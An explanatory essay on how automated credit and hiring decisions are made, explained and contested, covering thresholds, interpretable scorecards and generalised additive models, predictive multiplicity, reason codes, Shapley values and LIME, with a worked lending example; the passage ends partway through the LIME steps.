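# Explaining and contesting automated decisions in credit and hiring

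## How automated credit and hiring decisions are made, and what it means to explain one

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes or materially shapes. Lenders use such models to approve or refuse loans, and employers use them to sort job applications, often before anyone at the company has read them. The *affected person*, who is the borrower, applicant or worker being decided about, usually learns little beyond the outcome. Explaining the decision means describing how the model produced its output. Contesting it means arguing that it was wrong or unlawful and asking the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the model to decide, for a different one. Some deployers build their own models, and others buy them from a separate company, the *developer*.

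### From application to decision

Every system of this kind starts from something the deployer wants to know and cannot observe. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, an employer whether a candidate will do the job well. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set the process out formally. They write the unobserved fact as *y*, which equals 1 for a borrower who would repay and 0 for one who would not. What the lender does have is a set of *features*, items of information such as income or credit history that correlate with *y*. From past cases a model learns to estimate *p(x)*, the probability that *y* = 1 for someone with features *x*. The lender picks a *threshold*, τ, and approves the people whose estimate clears it:

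approve if *p̂(x̃)* > τ

The marks over the letters indicate the two main sources of error. The hat on *p̂* means that the model only estimates the true probability, and a different model or different training data would give a different estimate. The tilde on *x̃* means that the model uses the lender's records, which can be wrong because the applicant made a mistake on the form or the lender stored a wrong figure. Even if the estimate and the records were perfect, some people who would have repaid would fall below the threshold τ, because people with a low probability of repaying sometimes do repay. Setting τ therefore means choosing how many mistakes to accept, which Freiesleben and colleagues regard as an ethical choice.

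When someone applies for a small personal loan, the lender obtains their file from a credit bureau (a company that collects people's borrowing records), and software turns the application form and the file into features. The model produces a score, which either reaches the threshold or doesn't. Whether anyone at the lender reviews the case depends a good deal on the size of the loan. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's large banks, held workshops with 13 of them in 2025. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), models mostly supported human decisions on credit, but small retail loans often went through automatically. The banks also meant different things by a "human in the loop". At some, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked, which need not involve any power to change it.

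A job application tends to pass through more stages. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes them in *Key findings*, a chapter of its 2026 report on recruitment. Yes/no "kill questions" come first, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and a wrong answer ends the application. The ICO does not count this as a decision, because a fixed rule involves no evaluation of the person. Models then score and rank CVs, or score candidates' performance in games and psychometric tests or their answers in interviews. In one of the ICO's examples, a company gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles, and everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment of personality traits that the company thinks desirable.

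When applicants are ranked, the threshold depends on how many places or interview slots are available. A lender can approve everyone who reaches a fixed score, but an employer with 100 places cannot, so the same answers can succeed one year and fail the next. Ranking also affects where people are involved in the decision. The ICO saw a tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement, most clearly at the point of rejection. This is unsurprising, since much of the time a ranking tool saves is time people would otherwise spend reviewing the lowest-ranked applicants.

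### How widely lenders and employers use them

The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI, but its list of uses runs from credit scoring to writing up meetings. Using AI for credit scoring looks much rarer. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops did so, and the ECB put those ten at about 67% of the large banks that reported such a system in production. That implies roughly fifteen banks, whereas the ECB's 2024 data covered 110. The count probably understates automated scoring because it may exclude older statistical methods. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI's impact on banking* that it was still unclear whether logistic regression, a long-established way of turning features into a probability, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

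Some online lenders have gone much further. Upstart, an American company whose models are used by more than 100 banks and credit unions, says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its side. That figure covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person saw.

Most figures on hiring come from companies that sell software to employers or résumé help to applicants. Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026), based on a survey of more than 3,100 hiring managers, reported that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily and 41% trust it. Other surveys also show that use is common, but their results differ widely on whether software rejects people unaided. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reported a survey in which 6% of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review.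 WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) summarised another in which 65% said AI automatically rejected applicants before a human reviewed them.

Wording may account for part of that gap, since one manager might count a kill question as automatic rejection and another might not. But employers may also misjudge their own systems. In *Recruitment rewired*, the report's executive summary, the ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and found that many had not considered that this was happening. Its evidence came from just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk, so it can't be used to estimate a national percentage, but it is a reason to distrust percentages based on managers' own descriptions.

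### A worked example

Consider an invented lender that scores applicants on four features:

Score = 500 + income in thousands of dollars − 2 × debt ratio in percent + 5 × years of credit history − 10 × recent credit inquiries

An inquiry is a lender's check of someone's credit file after an application for credit. The lender approves anyone who scores 520 or above. Maria applies, and so does an applicant who is average on every feature:

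| Feature | Maria | Points | Average applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 500 | | 500 |
| Income ($ thousands) | 50 | +50 | 60 | +60 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 40 | −80 | 28 | −56 |
| Credit history (years) | 4 | +20 | 10 | +50 |
| Recent inquiries | 3 | −30 | 1 | −10 |
| **Score** | | **460** | | **544** |

Maria falls 60 points short and the lender refuses her. The average applicant clears the threshold by 24.

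Some real scoring systems are close to this. Cometa's conference slides, *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives*, associate traditional banks with logistic regression and points-based scorecards, and newer online lenders with more complicated models. But this difference is shrinking. Singh and colleagues found that the banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of questions (is the debt ratio above 35%? is the credit history shorter than five years?), and these models commonly combine the results of hundreds of trees.

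Under Maria's formula, one more inquiry lowers any applicant's score by ten points. In a model made of many trees, the effect of an inquiry can depend on the applicant's other features. It might not change the score of someone with a twenty-year history but lower a newcomer's a great deal, so no short list of weights can explain the decision. Someone has to compute the explanation with a second method, and the result can match the model's actual working closely or poorly. This match is called *faithfulness*. With Maria's formula, anybody can check it by arithmetic, which is the main reason to use such a simple example.

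Lenders vary in how well they can explain how their systems reach decisions. Most banks in the workshops told the ECB they could do so in detail, but some said they could name only the main risk drivers behind an output. The banks did not agree on what "explainability" means. The ECB published the banks' accounts without assessing them.

### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

Openness about automated decisions can mean two different things. *Transparency of design* is disclosure about a system as a whole, covering how the developer built and tested it and how the deployer uses it. An *individual explanation* is an account of why the system gave one particular person the output it did. Even extensive openness of one kind does not necessarily provide the other.

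Suppose Maria's lender publishes its formula and threshold, which is more than most lenders would disclose. Her true debt ratio is 10%, but the lender's file shows 40% because the credit bureau has attached a stranger's loan to her record. She puts her own figures into the formula, gets exactly 520, and expects approval, but the lender refuses her. The formula is correct and complete, yet she cannot tell from it which entry in the file is wrong. A debt ratio 30 points too high would explain the 60-point gap between her score and the lender's, but so would six inquiries she never prompted. If the lender had told her it used a debt ratio of 40%, she would have seen the error at once.

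In practice, applicants receive far less information than a published formula would give them. The ICO found that employers often gave candidates only general information about their recruitment tools, a reference to another company's privacy policy, or both.

A true explanation of a decision also may not show whether the decision was justified. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs based on personality tests. Suppose an employer had truthfully told Behm that he would have had an interview with a better test result. Huang and Grote think this would have helped him, and that he could hardly have built a case if it were false. But it would not have shown that his illness caused the low result, or that the illness had no bearing on the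 work. It also would not have shown whether the test predicts anyone's performance in such jobs. Testing that requires results from many applicants and some measure of how the successful ones performed, which an explanation of a single rejection doesn't contain.

Good overall results would not have answered Behm's complaint either. Huang and Grote point out that a model may perform similarly across demographic groups and still give an individual grounds to say that it discriminated against him. A model may also harm a group unjustly without harming each of its members.

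### Three purposes of an explanation

Whether an explanation is good depends on what someone wants to use it for. Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes: justifying the use of a model, helping a person get a better result in future (*recourse*), and giving them grounds to challenge a past result (*contestation*).

Justification concerns the model as a whole and everyone it might be used on. It is partly moral, covering questions such as whether the employer keeps race and gender out of the process and protects applicants' privacy. It also concerns reliability, which developers and deployers have the burden of proving. Huang and Grote argue that ordinary applicants can't be expected to validate a statistical model but are entitled to assurance that experts have done so to a proper standard.

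People disagree about how much explanation this requires. The standard approach in machine learning is to trust a model if it performs well on data held back from training, whether or not anyone understands its inner workings. Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, argues in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that a bank cannot truly control a model unless it can explain the model's behaviour in terms meaningful for decision-making. Test performance is a good guide as long as new applicants resemble those in the test data. It is less reliable when they don't, for example when a lender tests its model on loans from good years and then uses it in a recession. Huang and Grote acknowledge such failures, but they also cite researchers who think that explanations are at best a sanity check here, and that better data preparation or software that flags unfamiliar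 cases would help more.

A person seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and wants to know what to change to get a better result in the future. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have secured an interview. The advice has to concern something the person can change, so telling applicants that they would have succeeded if they were three years younger is no use. Recourse also presumes some cooperation, since the applicant trusts both the model and the advice. Freiesleben and colleagues add that successful recourse changes the underlying fact as well as the decision, so that a borrower who would have defaulted becomes one who repays.

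Contestation concerns a past decision, and the affected person starts from the belief that something went wrong. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the borrower would have repaid all along, and the aim is to make the decision reflect that. The relationship is now adversarial. The person with the least information has to find the error, and the deployer may have reasons to hide it, since an exposed mistake can damage trust in it or lead to liability. Huang and Grote therefore set a modest standard, under which the person needs enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review, but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision. This information need not be an explanation in the strict sense, and a statement that the model was highly uncertain about this applicant could be enough.

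Advice meant for one purpose can be useless for another. Telling Maria, whose file includes a stranger's loan, that she would qualify if she cut her debt ratio to 10% is accurate about the model but doesn't help her, because her actual debt ratio is already 10%. Recourse also depends on things people can change, while a discrimination challenge often depends on traits they can't, such as race or age. Huang and Grote therefore doubt that a single statement of what would have changed the outcome can serve both purposes.

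Huang and Grote mention a broader definition of contestability that includes many questions about whether an organisation should use the model at all. They prefer a narrower one because the information that justifies a system for a whole population may be very different from what one person needs to understand and challenge one decision. The narrower definition seems right as a guide to what deployers should disclose, although Behm's case shows that a person may need evidence of both kinds. Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that the model alone decides. Where a loan officer or recruiter makes the final decision, the affected person also needs to know how that human used the score, because they may have misused a sound recommendation or overridden a bad one.

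## What can be disclosed about a system as a whole

Disclosure about a system's design ranges from one sentence in a job advertisement to a copy of the working model. Fuller disclosure usually takes more expertise to use, so the fullest is not always the most helpful to an applicant.

### From a notice to the working model

The least a deployer can disclose is that it uses an automated system. Any applicant can understand such a notice, and the other forms of disclosure depend on it, since someone who believes a recruiter read her CV has no reason to ask how a model scored it. An applicant who receives only this notice still won't know what the system measures, how often it is wrong or whether anyone checks its output.

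The best-known format for documenting a model is the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. In this short document, the developer describes what the model is for, which uses it doesn't suit, what data went into it and how well it performed, with separate results for different groups of people. Huang and Grote see model cards as a way to tell the public how reliable a model is and which value judgements went into it. Auditors, regulators and deployers choosing a product are probably best placed to use them. But they have to take much of a card on trust, because the developer writes it and picks the tests, and the model may do worse on the deployer's own applicants.

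The EU's AI Act requires developers to document high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and recruitment tools. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must report performance to the authorities under Article 11 and to deployers under Article 13. Neither article requires them to give that information to the affected person. (The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, before the EU took up a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.) The paper also argues that developers must report how well a system performs for particular individuals, because the Act mentions accuracy for "specific persons". But the Act's phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a developer could plausibly comply by reporting only group figures.

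Test results let outsiders compare systems, but a single figure can mislead. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested credit models on 107,789 cases, of which 2,468, about 2.3%, ended in default. A model that predicted no defaults would have been right 97.7% of the time without identifying a single defaulter. Researchers therefore often report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. An AUC, like the group comparisons in published bias audits, describes results for many people and can't show whether the model judged a particular applicant correctly.

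A list of features is easier for applicants to use, because they can see whether the model uses anything irrelevant or objectionable. FICO, the company behind America's most widely used credit scores, publishes five broad categories with approximate weights: payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each. Applicants can tell from this that late payments matter a lot, but they can't calculate a score. A complete list of features can be too long to read. Zhao and Cochran derived 1,976 features from bank account records alone.

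If a lender discloses a scoring formula that fits on one line, applicants can calculate their own scores. For a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, the equivalent is a file containing thousands of yes/no questions, and even an expert would learn about the model mostly by running it on examples. Publishing the code may reveal less than it seems to, because the code that trains a model is separate from the trained model with its learned numbers. Without those numbers, or the data to reproduce them, nobody can recalculate a decision.

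Finally, the deployer can let people submit alternative inputs to the model and see the output for each, without showing them the model's contents. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *what-if access*. Huang and Grote propose a similar arrangement that limits the number of queries per person. An applicant could test whether a corrected debt figure would have changed the result, and a researcher allowed more queries could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ in one feature. Neither would learn whether the model's predictions come true, because that requires records of who repaid.

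### Trade secrets and gaming

Developers often object that disclosure would give away a product they spent money building. The concern applies to what-if access too. Maria's formula contains five unknown numbers, the starting score and four weights, so anyone who sees the scores for five suitably different applications can work out all five numbers by solving five equations. A model made of many decision trees takes far more queries to copy, as does one that returns only "approve" or "refuse". The risk of copying is a good reason to limit queries and perhaps to withhold exact scores.

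Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold other information about a system than to withhold the full model. A notice, a set of test results or a general list of features gives a competitor little to copy, and a developer can show the full model to a regulator or auditor who has a duty to keep it confidential. European courts have had to weigh trade secrets against applicants' rights, but much useful disclosure doesn't raise that conflict.

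A second objection is that people will game a system they understand. A job applicant who learns that a screening tool counts mentions of a programming language can add the word to a CV without learning the language. If enough people do this, the feature stops predicting anything, which hurts both the employer and honest applicants. In lending, some Americans in the 2000s paid strangers to add them to old credit card accounts in good standing. This raised their credit scores without making them better borrowers, and FICO adjusted its scoring in response.

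How much this objection matters depends on the feature. Someone who pays off debt to improve a debt ratio isn't gaming the system, because lower debt makes repayment easier. The objection is strongest for answers that an applicant can easily fake and the deployer can't verify, such as those in a personality test. Secrecy only partly protects against this. The people who paid to be added to strangers' accounts had only a general idea of what raised a FICO score, without knowing the formula.

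### Models that people can read

A deployer can avoid part of the problem by choosing a model that a person can follow. Lenders have traditionally used *scorecards*, such as Maria's formula. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a scorecard as a linear model that assigns points to features.

Real scorecards usually divide each feature into ranges first. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, use the standard method, which gives each range a number called its *weight of evidence*:

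weight of evidence = ln(share of all repayers in the range ÷ share of all defaulters in the range)

Suppose that 10% of the borrowers who repaid had four or more recent inquiries, compared with 20% of those who defaulted. The weight of evidence for that range is ln(0.5), or about −0.69, and the negative value indicates a higher risk of default. The developer then uses logistic regression to estimate how much each feature should count, and converts the results into points that anyone can add up.

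A *rule list* is a short series of if-then statements that the system applies in order. A lender might refuse anyone with a debt ratio above 35% and less than five years of credit history, then refuse anyone with more than five recent inquiries, and approve everyone else. Maria, with a recorded debt ratio of 40% and four years of history, is refused under the first rule and can understand the decision from that rule alone.

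*Generalised additive models* are more flexible than scorecards but keep the adding up:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of default, and g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a starting value. Each f_j is a curve showing how much feature j contributes at each value. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary scorecard without ranges. If the lines can bend, the first credit inquiry might add almost nothing to an applicant's predicted risk and the sixth might add a great deal. Since each curve involves only one feature, the developer can print them all as charts, and an applicant's result is the sum of one reading from each chart.

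Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested a modern version called the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It fits a very small decision tree to one feature, then fits another to the next feature to reduce the remaining error, and keeps cycling through the features for up to ten thousand rounds. The software then merges each feature's trees into a single curve.

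An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features, which are harder to read. In one of Schwartz and colleagues' models, the term for income and loan size suggested that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. The separate curves for income and loan size looked sensible. The model adds the pair term to those curves, so its overall prediction may also have been sensible, but somebody reading the pair term alone would be misled. Including nine pair terms improved the F1 score, a measure of how well the model identifies defaulters, by at most 0.4%, so leaving them out made little difference.

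*Monotonic constraints* offer a partial alternative for models that nobody can interpret. The developer forces the output to move in only one direction as a feature changes, so that, for example, a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. This rules out one kind of absurd result, though it doesn't reveal how the model works. Occasionally it also rules out a real pattern. Freiesleben and colleagues note that exceptionally high incomes can go with volatile self-employment, which may reduce the probability of repayment.

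### Should lenders and employers use only readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for using interpretable models in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A *black box* is a model whose workings people can't follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin mainly argues that an explanation produced afterwards is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the first. So it must be wrong somewhere, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a false account of one case in ten. Even where the two models agree on the result, they may reach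 it from different features.

Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. Black boxes have a clear advantage with images and sound, but Rudin argued that this advantage mostly disappears with tables of meaningful features, such as a credit file, once the developer has prepared the data carefully. Rudin's evidence included a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate readable model exists.

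A 2018 competition had already partly tested this. FICO, with Google and several universities, gave teams data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit lines and asked them to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, after finding that it predicted about as well as the black boxes they tried. FICO gave the team a special award, and the main prize went to IBM researchers whose method also produced short, readable rules. The result was encouraging for Rudin's position but didn't settle it, because the competition used one fairly small dataset that FICO had already cleaned and organised.

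Defenders of complex models reply that they predict better, and that better predictions help borrowers too. Three recent comparisons give AUCs for logistic regression and for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees:

| Study | Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Cochran | US credit bureau files | 0.865 | 0.883 | none |
| Schwartz and colleagues | US peer-to-peer loans | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.674 (EBM) |
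| Kanziga and colleagues | Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 (hybrid) |

Even a gap of 0.018, as in Zhao and Cochran's study, made a visible difference in their simulation of a cautious lender. XGBoost raised the approval rate from 65.2% to 67.7%, while the share of future defaulters who got approved fell by at least 9%. They estimated that a gain of this size across the whole American market would mean about two million more credit card accounts a year. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One helped to fund the study, and the sample leaned towards people with good credit. The more important limitation for this dispute is that Zhao and Cochran compared XGBoost only with logistic regression. Their result is evidence against old-fashioned scorecards, but they didn't test whether a more flexible model that is still readable could have closed the gap.

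Schwartz and colleagues did test one, and it performed slightly better than both alternatives. A model with ten features did almost as well as one with all 87, and it is much easier to read. But they didn't tune their models extensively, and more tuning could easily change differences of less than 0.01.

Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise in which XGBoost corrects the errors of a scorecard. This recovered all the accuracy that the scorecard had lost, but made the results considerably harder to read. The scorecard supplied at least 90% of the result for only 6.3% of the people in the Taiwanese test data. The researchers then applied the method to data from four East African countries, predicting who had a bank account as a stand-in for who might get a loan. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to receive a result that depended heavily on the opaque XGBoost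 correction, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling.

Together, these results suggest that a readable model may be as accurate as a black box, or nearly so, but that requiring plain logistic regression can meaningfully reduce accuracy. None of the three studies compared carefully tuned EBM and XGBoost models on full credit bureau files, which would be the most informative test for an ordinary lender. Until someone publishes that comparison, it seems reasonable to ask a lender that wants to use a black box to show what it gains over the best readable model it could build.

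### Many models, equally good

Readable models can match the accuracy of complex ones partly because many different models usually predict about equally well on the same problem. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Some of the variety comes from deliberate decisions, such as which type of model to use, but Freiesleben and colleagues point out that developers also make some choices by convention and others arbitrarily, such as the random number that starts the training process. Rudin used the effect to argue for readable models, reasoning that if a great many models do about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. A developer still has to find that model.

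Frohnapfel and colleagues define the *Rashomon set* as all the models whose accuracy falls within a small margin ε of the best one, g₀:

R = {g : accuracy(g) ≥ accuracy(g₀) − ε}

The worry for applicants is that models with about the same accuracy can give the same person different predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) named this problem *predictive multiplicity*. One of its examples has 100 people in four groups of 25, and four models. Each model is wrong about a different group and right about the other three, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of the models give different predictions for 50 people. Whichever model is used, all 100 people would get a different result under at least one of the others, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of the four.

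Marx and colleagues also proved a limit on how often two models can disagree. With yes/no predictions, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. If the best model has an error rate of R and the other has an error rate of at most R + ε, they can disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. In the example, R is 25% and ε is zero, which gives the 50% above. Outcomes that are harder to predict leave more room for arbitrary differences between models, and neither loan repayment nor job performance is easy to predict.

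Marx and colleagues measured this problem using records of people whom COMPAS had scored. Switching from the most accurate linear model to one only 1% less accurate could change the prediction for over 17% of people. For 44%, the prediction depended on which of the competing models someone chose. Frohnapfel and colleagues later found similar results on COMPAS data with small decision trees. For 48% of people, at least one of 500 good trees disagreed with the rest, and in the complete set of more than two million good trees the figure was 52%.

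These percentages are about reoffending, so they don't apply directly to credit or hiring. They also count a person as affected even if only one model out of millions gives a different result. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore propose a *conflict ratio* for each individual, which is the share of models that disagree with the majority. If 110 of 200 models would refuse an applicant and 90 would approve, the ratio is 90/200, or 0.45, and the decision is close to a coin toss. If only two would approve, the ratio is 0.01 and the refusal looks reliable. In their experiments, a few hundred models were enough for a reasonable estimate, provided that they varied the training data as well as the settings, so the method would be practical for a lender. They suggest sending high-conflict cases to a human, while Freiesleben and colleagues also treat conflict as a ground for challenging the decision.

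When a person makes the final decision, a disagreement between models may not change the outcome, because a different score may not sway that person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether it does. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites studies in which explanations of equally good models conflicted about which features mattered, so the reasons an applicant receives may also depend on an arbitrary choice between models.

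*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) reviews several responses. A deployer can search the Rashomon set for a model that discriminates less, or combine the predictions of many models so that no single arbitrary choice decides the case. Combining models can make the result harder to read, however. The average of several scorecards is another scorecard, but a vote among hundreds of rule lists is hard to follow. Another proposal is for each deployer to pick a model at random from the set, because if every lender used the same model, a person whom that model misjudged would be refused everywhere.

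### What a readable model still leaves open

As Maria's case showed, a clear formula doesn't reveal a wrong entry in the file. Freiesleben and colleagues list other such errors, including duplicate entries in a credit history and court records that belong to someone with the same name. Applicants often can't see these errors because they know only the information they entered themselves. Once they have seen the file, they can easily use a readable model to work out how an error affected the decision.

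The model may also predict the wrong thing, because developers have to train it on something they can record. Huang and Grote mention a medical model that used health costs to stand for health needs, although people may need care that nobody has paid for. Credit models have a milder version of the problem. Zhao and Cochran counted a loan as a default if, within 12 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or had a worse outcome, such as repossession or bankruptcy. That definition includes borrowers who fall 90 days behind but later repay in full, and it misses those who stop paying for good in the second year.

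Choosing what a model should predict is harder in hiring than in credit, because employers have no record as clear as a missed payment. A model trained on managers' ratings learns to predict whom managers rate highly, whether or not those people do the job best. An applicant could read every weight in such a model and check the arithmetic without finding the mistake, which was to use ratings as the target.

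## Reasons drawn from the factors behind a score

When an American lender refuses credit, it usually gives the applicant up to four *reason codes*, short standard phrases such as "length of credit history" or "number of recent inquiries". Each one names a factor that lowered the applicant's score. To choose them, the lender calculates how much each factor lowered the score, and the result depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

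### From a score to a reason code

Maria scored 460 and needed 520. To find out what each feature cost her, the lender picks a *baseline*, a real or invented applicant to compare her with, and multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the two:

points lost = weight × (baseline value − Maria's value)

Maria's credit history is six years shorter than the average applicant's, and each year is worth five points, so she loses 30 points on history. The table repeats this calculation for every feature, and then for a best-case applicant with a high income, a long history, no debt and no inquiries.

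| Feature | Average applicant | Points Maria loses | Best case | Points Maria loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history (years) | 10 | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 28 | 24 | 0 | 80 |
| Recent inquiries | 1 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Income ($ thousands) | 60 | 10 | 120 | 70 |
| **Total** | | **84** | | **235** |

The totals match the gaps between Maria's score and those of the two baselines, 544 and 695. The lender then ranks the losses, ignores any feature on which the applicant did better than the baseline, and translates the largest into codes. If the lender gives two reasons, Maria's notice lists history and debt under the average baseline, but debt and income under the best-case baseline. Income moves from last place to second, although the model, her file and the decision haven't changed.

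Both calculations are correct. One explains why Maria scored below a typical applicant, and the other why she scored below an ideal one. If the model has only four features, a lender that gives four reasons will list the same ones either way, but in a different order. If it has hundreds, the choice of baseline can determine which reasons the lender lists.

American lenders may compare an applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, according to the official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. They may also use other methods that give substantially similar results. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) reported that lenders commonly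 used a baseline at or near the maximum value of each feature, much like Maria's best case. Nair and colleagues thought the median or another percentile was more reasonable.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline close to the threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. This seems right, since a baseline that scores exactly 520 would divide up only the 60 points Maria was short. But many different applicants score 520, and the reasons depend on which one is the baseline. If the baseline applicant matches Maria except for a debt ratio of 10%, she loses all 60 points on debt. If the applicant instead matches her except for a credit history of 16 years, she loses all 60 on history.

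### Shapley values

Maria's formula makes the arithmetic easy because each feature adds or subtracts points independently of the others. The same method works for generalised additive models, where the points lost on a feature are the difference between two readings from its curve. The method does not work when features interact.

Suppose the lender adds a rule that deducts another 40 points from anyone with less than five years of history and two or more recent inquiries. Maria meets both conditions and falls to 420, while the average applicant stays at 544. Neither her short history nor her inquiries alone would have triggered the deduction, so it isn't obvious which should be counted as the cause.

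*Feature attribution* methods divide a model's output among its features, giving each a share. The best-known approach adapts a 1953 result by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who studied how to divide the earnings of a group of people working together. His solution imagines them joining the group one at a time, credits each person with the increase in earnings when they join, and averages over every possible order. For a credit score, the lender starts with the baseline applicant and replaces the features one at a time with Maria's:

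| Order | Points lost on history | Points lost on inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| History changes first | 30 | 60 |
| Inquiries change first | 70 | 20 |
| **Average** | **50** | **40** |

When history changes first, it lowers the score by the usual 30 points, and inquiries then lower it by their usual 20 plus the 40-point penalty. When inquiries change first, the penalty counts toward history instead. Averaging the two orders splits the penalty equally, so history's share is 50 points and inquiries' share is 40. Debt and income don't interact with anything, so their shares remain 24 and 10. Inquiries now rank above debt, and the four shares add up to the full gap of 124 points.

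For a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *k* is:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out *k*, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the score of an application with Maria's values for the features in S and the baseline values for the rest. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *k*. With two features it is always ½, which gives the averages in the table (as negative numbers, since v is the score, not the loss).

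Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the baseline.
- *Symmetry*: two features that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a feature that never changes the output gets a share of zero.
- *Additivity*: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two models.

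This proof applies once someone has chosen v, including the baseline, so it doesn't make a Shapley explanation the only correct one. Nair and colleagues compare the refused applicant with a single reference applicant, a method known as *Baseline Shapley*. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, now the most popular version, in 2017. It instead averages over many possible values for the features outside S.

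The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Four features have 16 combinations, 20 have more than a million, and some credit models use hundreds. SHAP software therefore relies on approximations, or on shortcuts that use the structure of decision trees.

Shanklin and colleagues point out a problem with splitting a joint effect equally. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's predicted risk by 4 units, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units on their own, and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the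 applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always solve this. If a lender imposes a single penalty when either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so each problem would get a share of zero even though together they caused the whole penalty.

### LIME

Another popular method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), comes from a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. It builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases similar to the applicant's. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) calls this kind of imitation an "explanation model". For Maria, LIME would work as follows:

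1. Invent a large number of applicants by randomly changing Maria's features.
2. Run each invented applicant through the lender's model and record the score.
3. Give each one a weight, with more weight for those who resemble Maria more closely.
4. Fit a linear model g to the lender's model f by making the weighted error, Σ weight × (f − g)², as small as possible.
5. Report the coefficients of g as the explanation.

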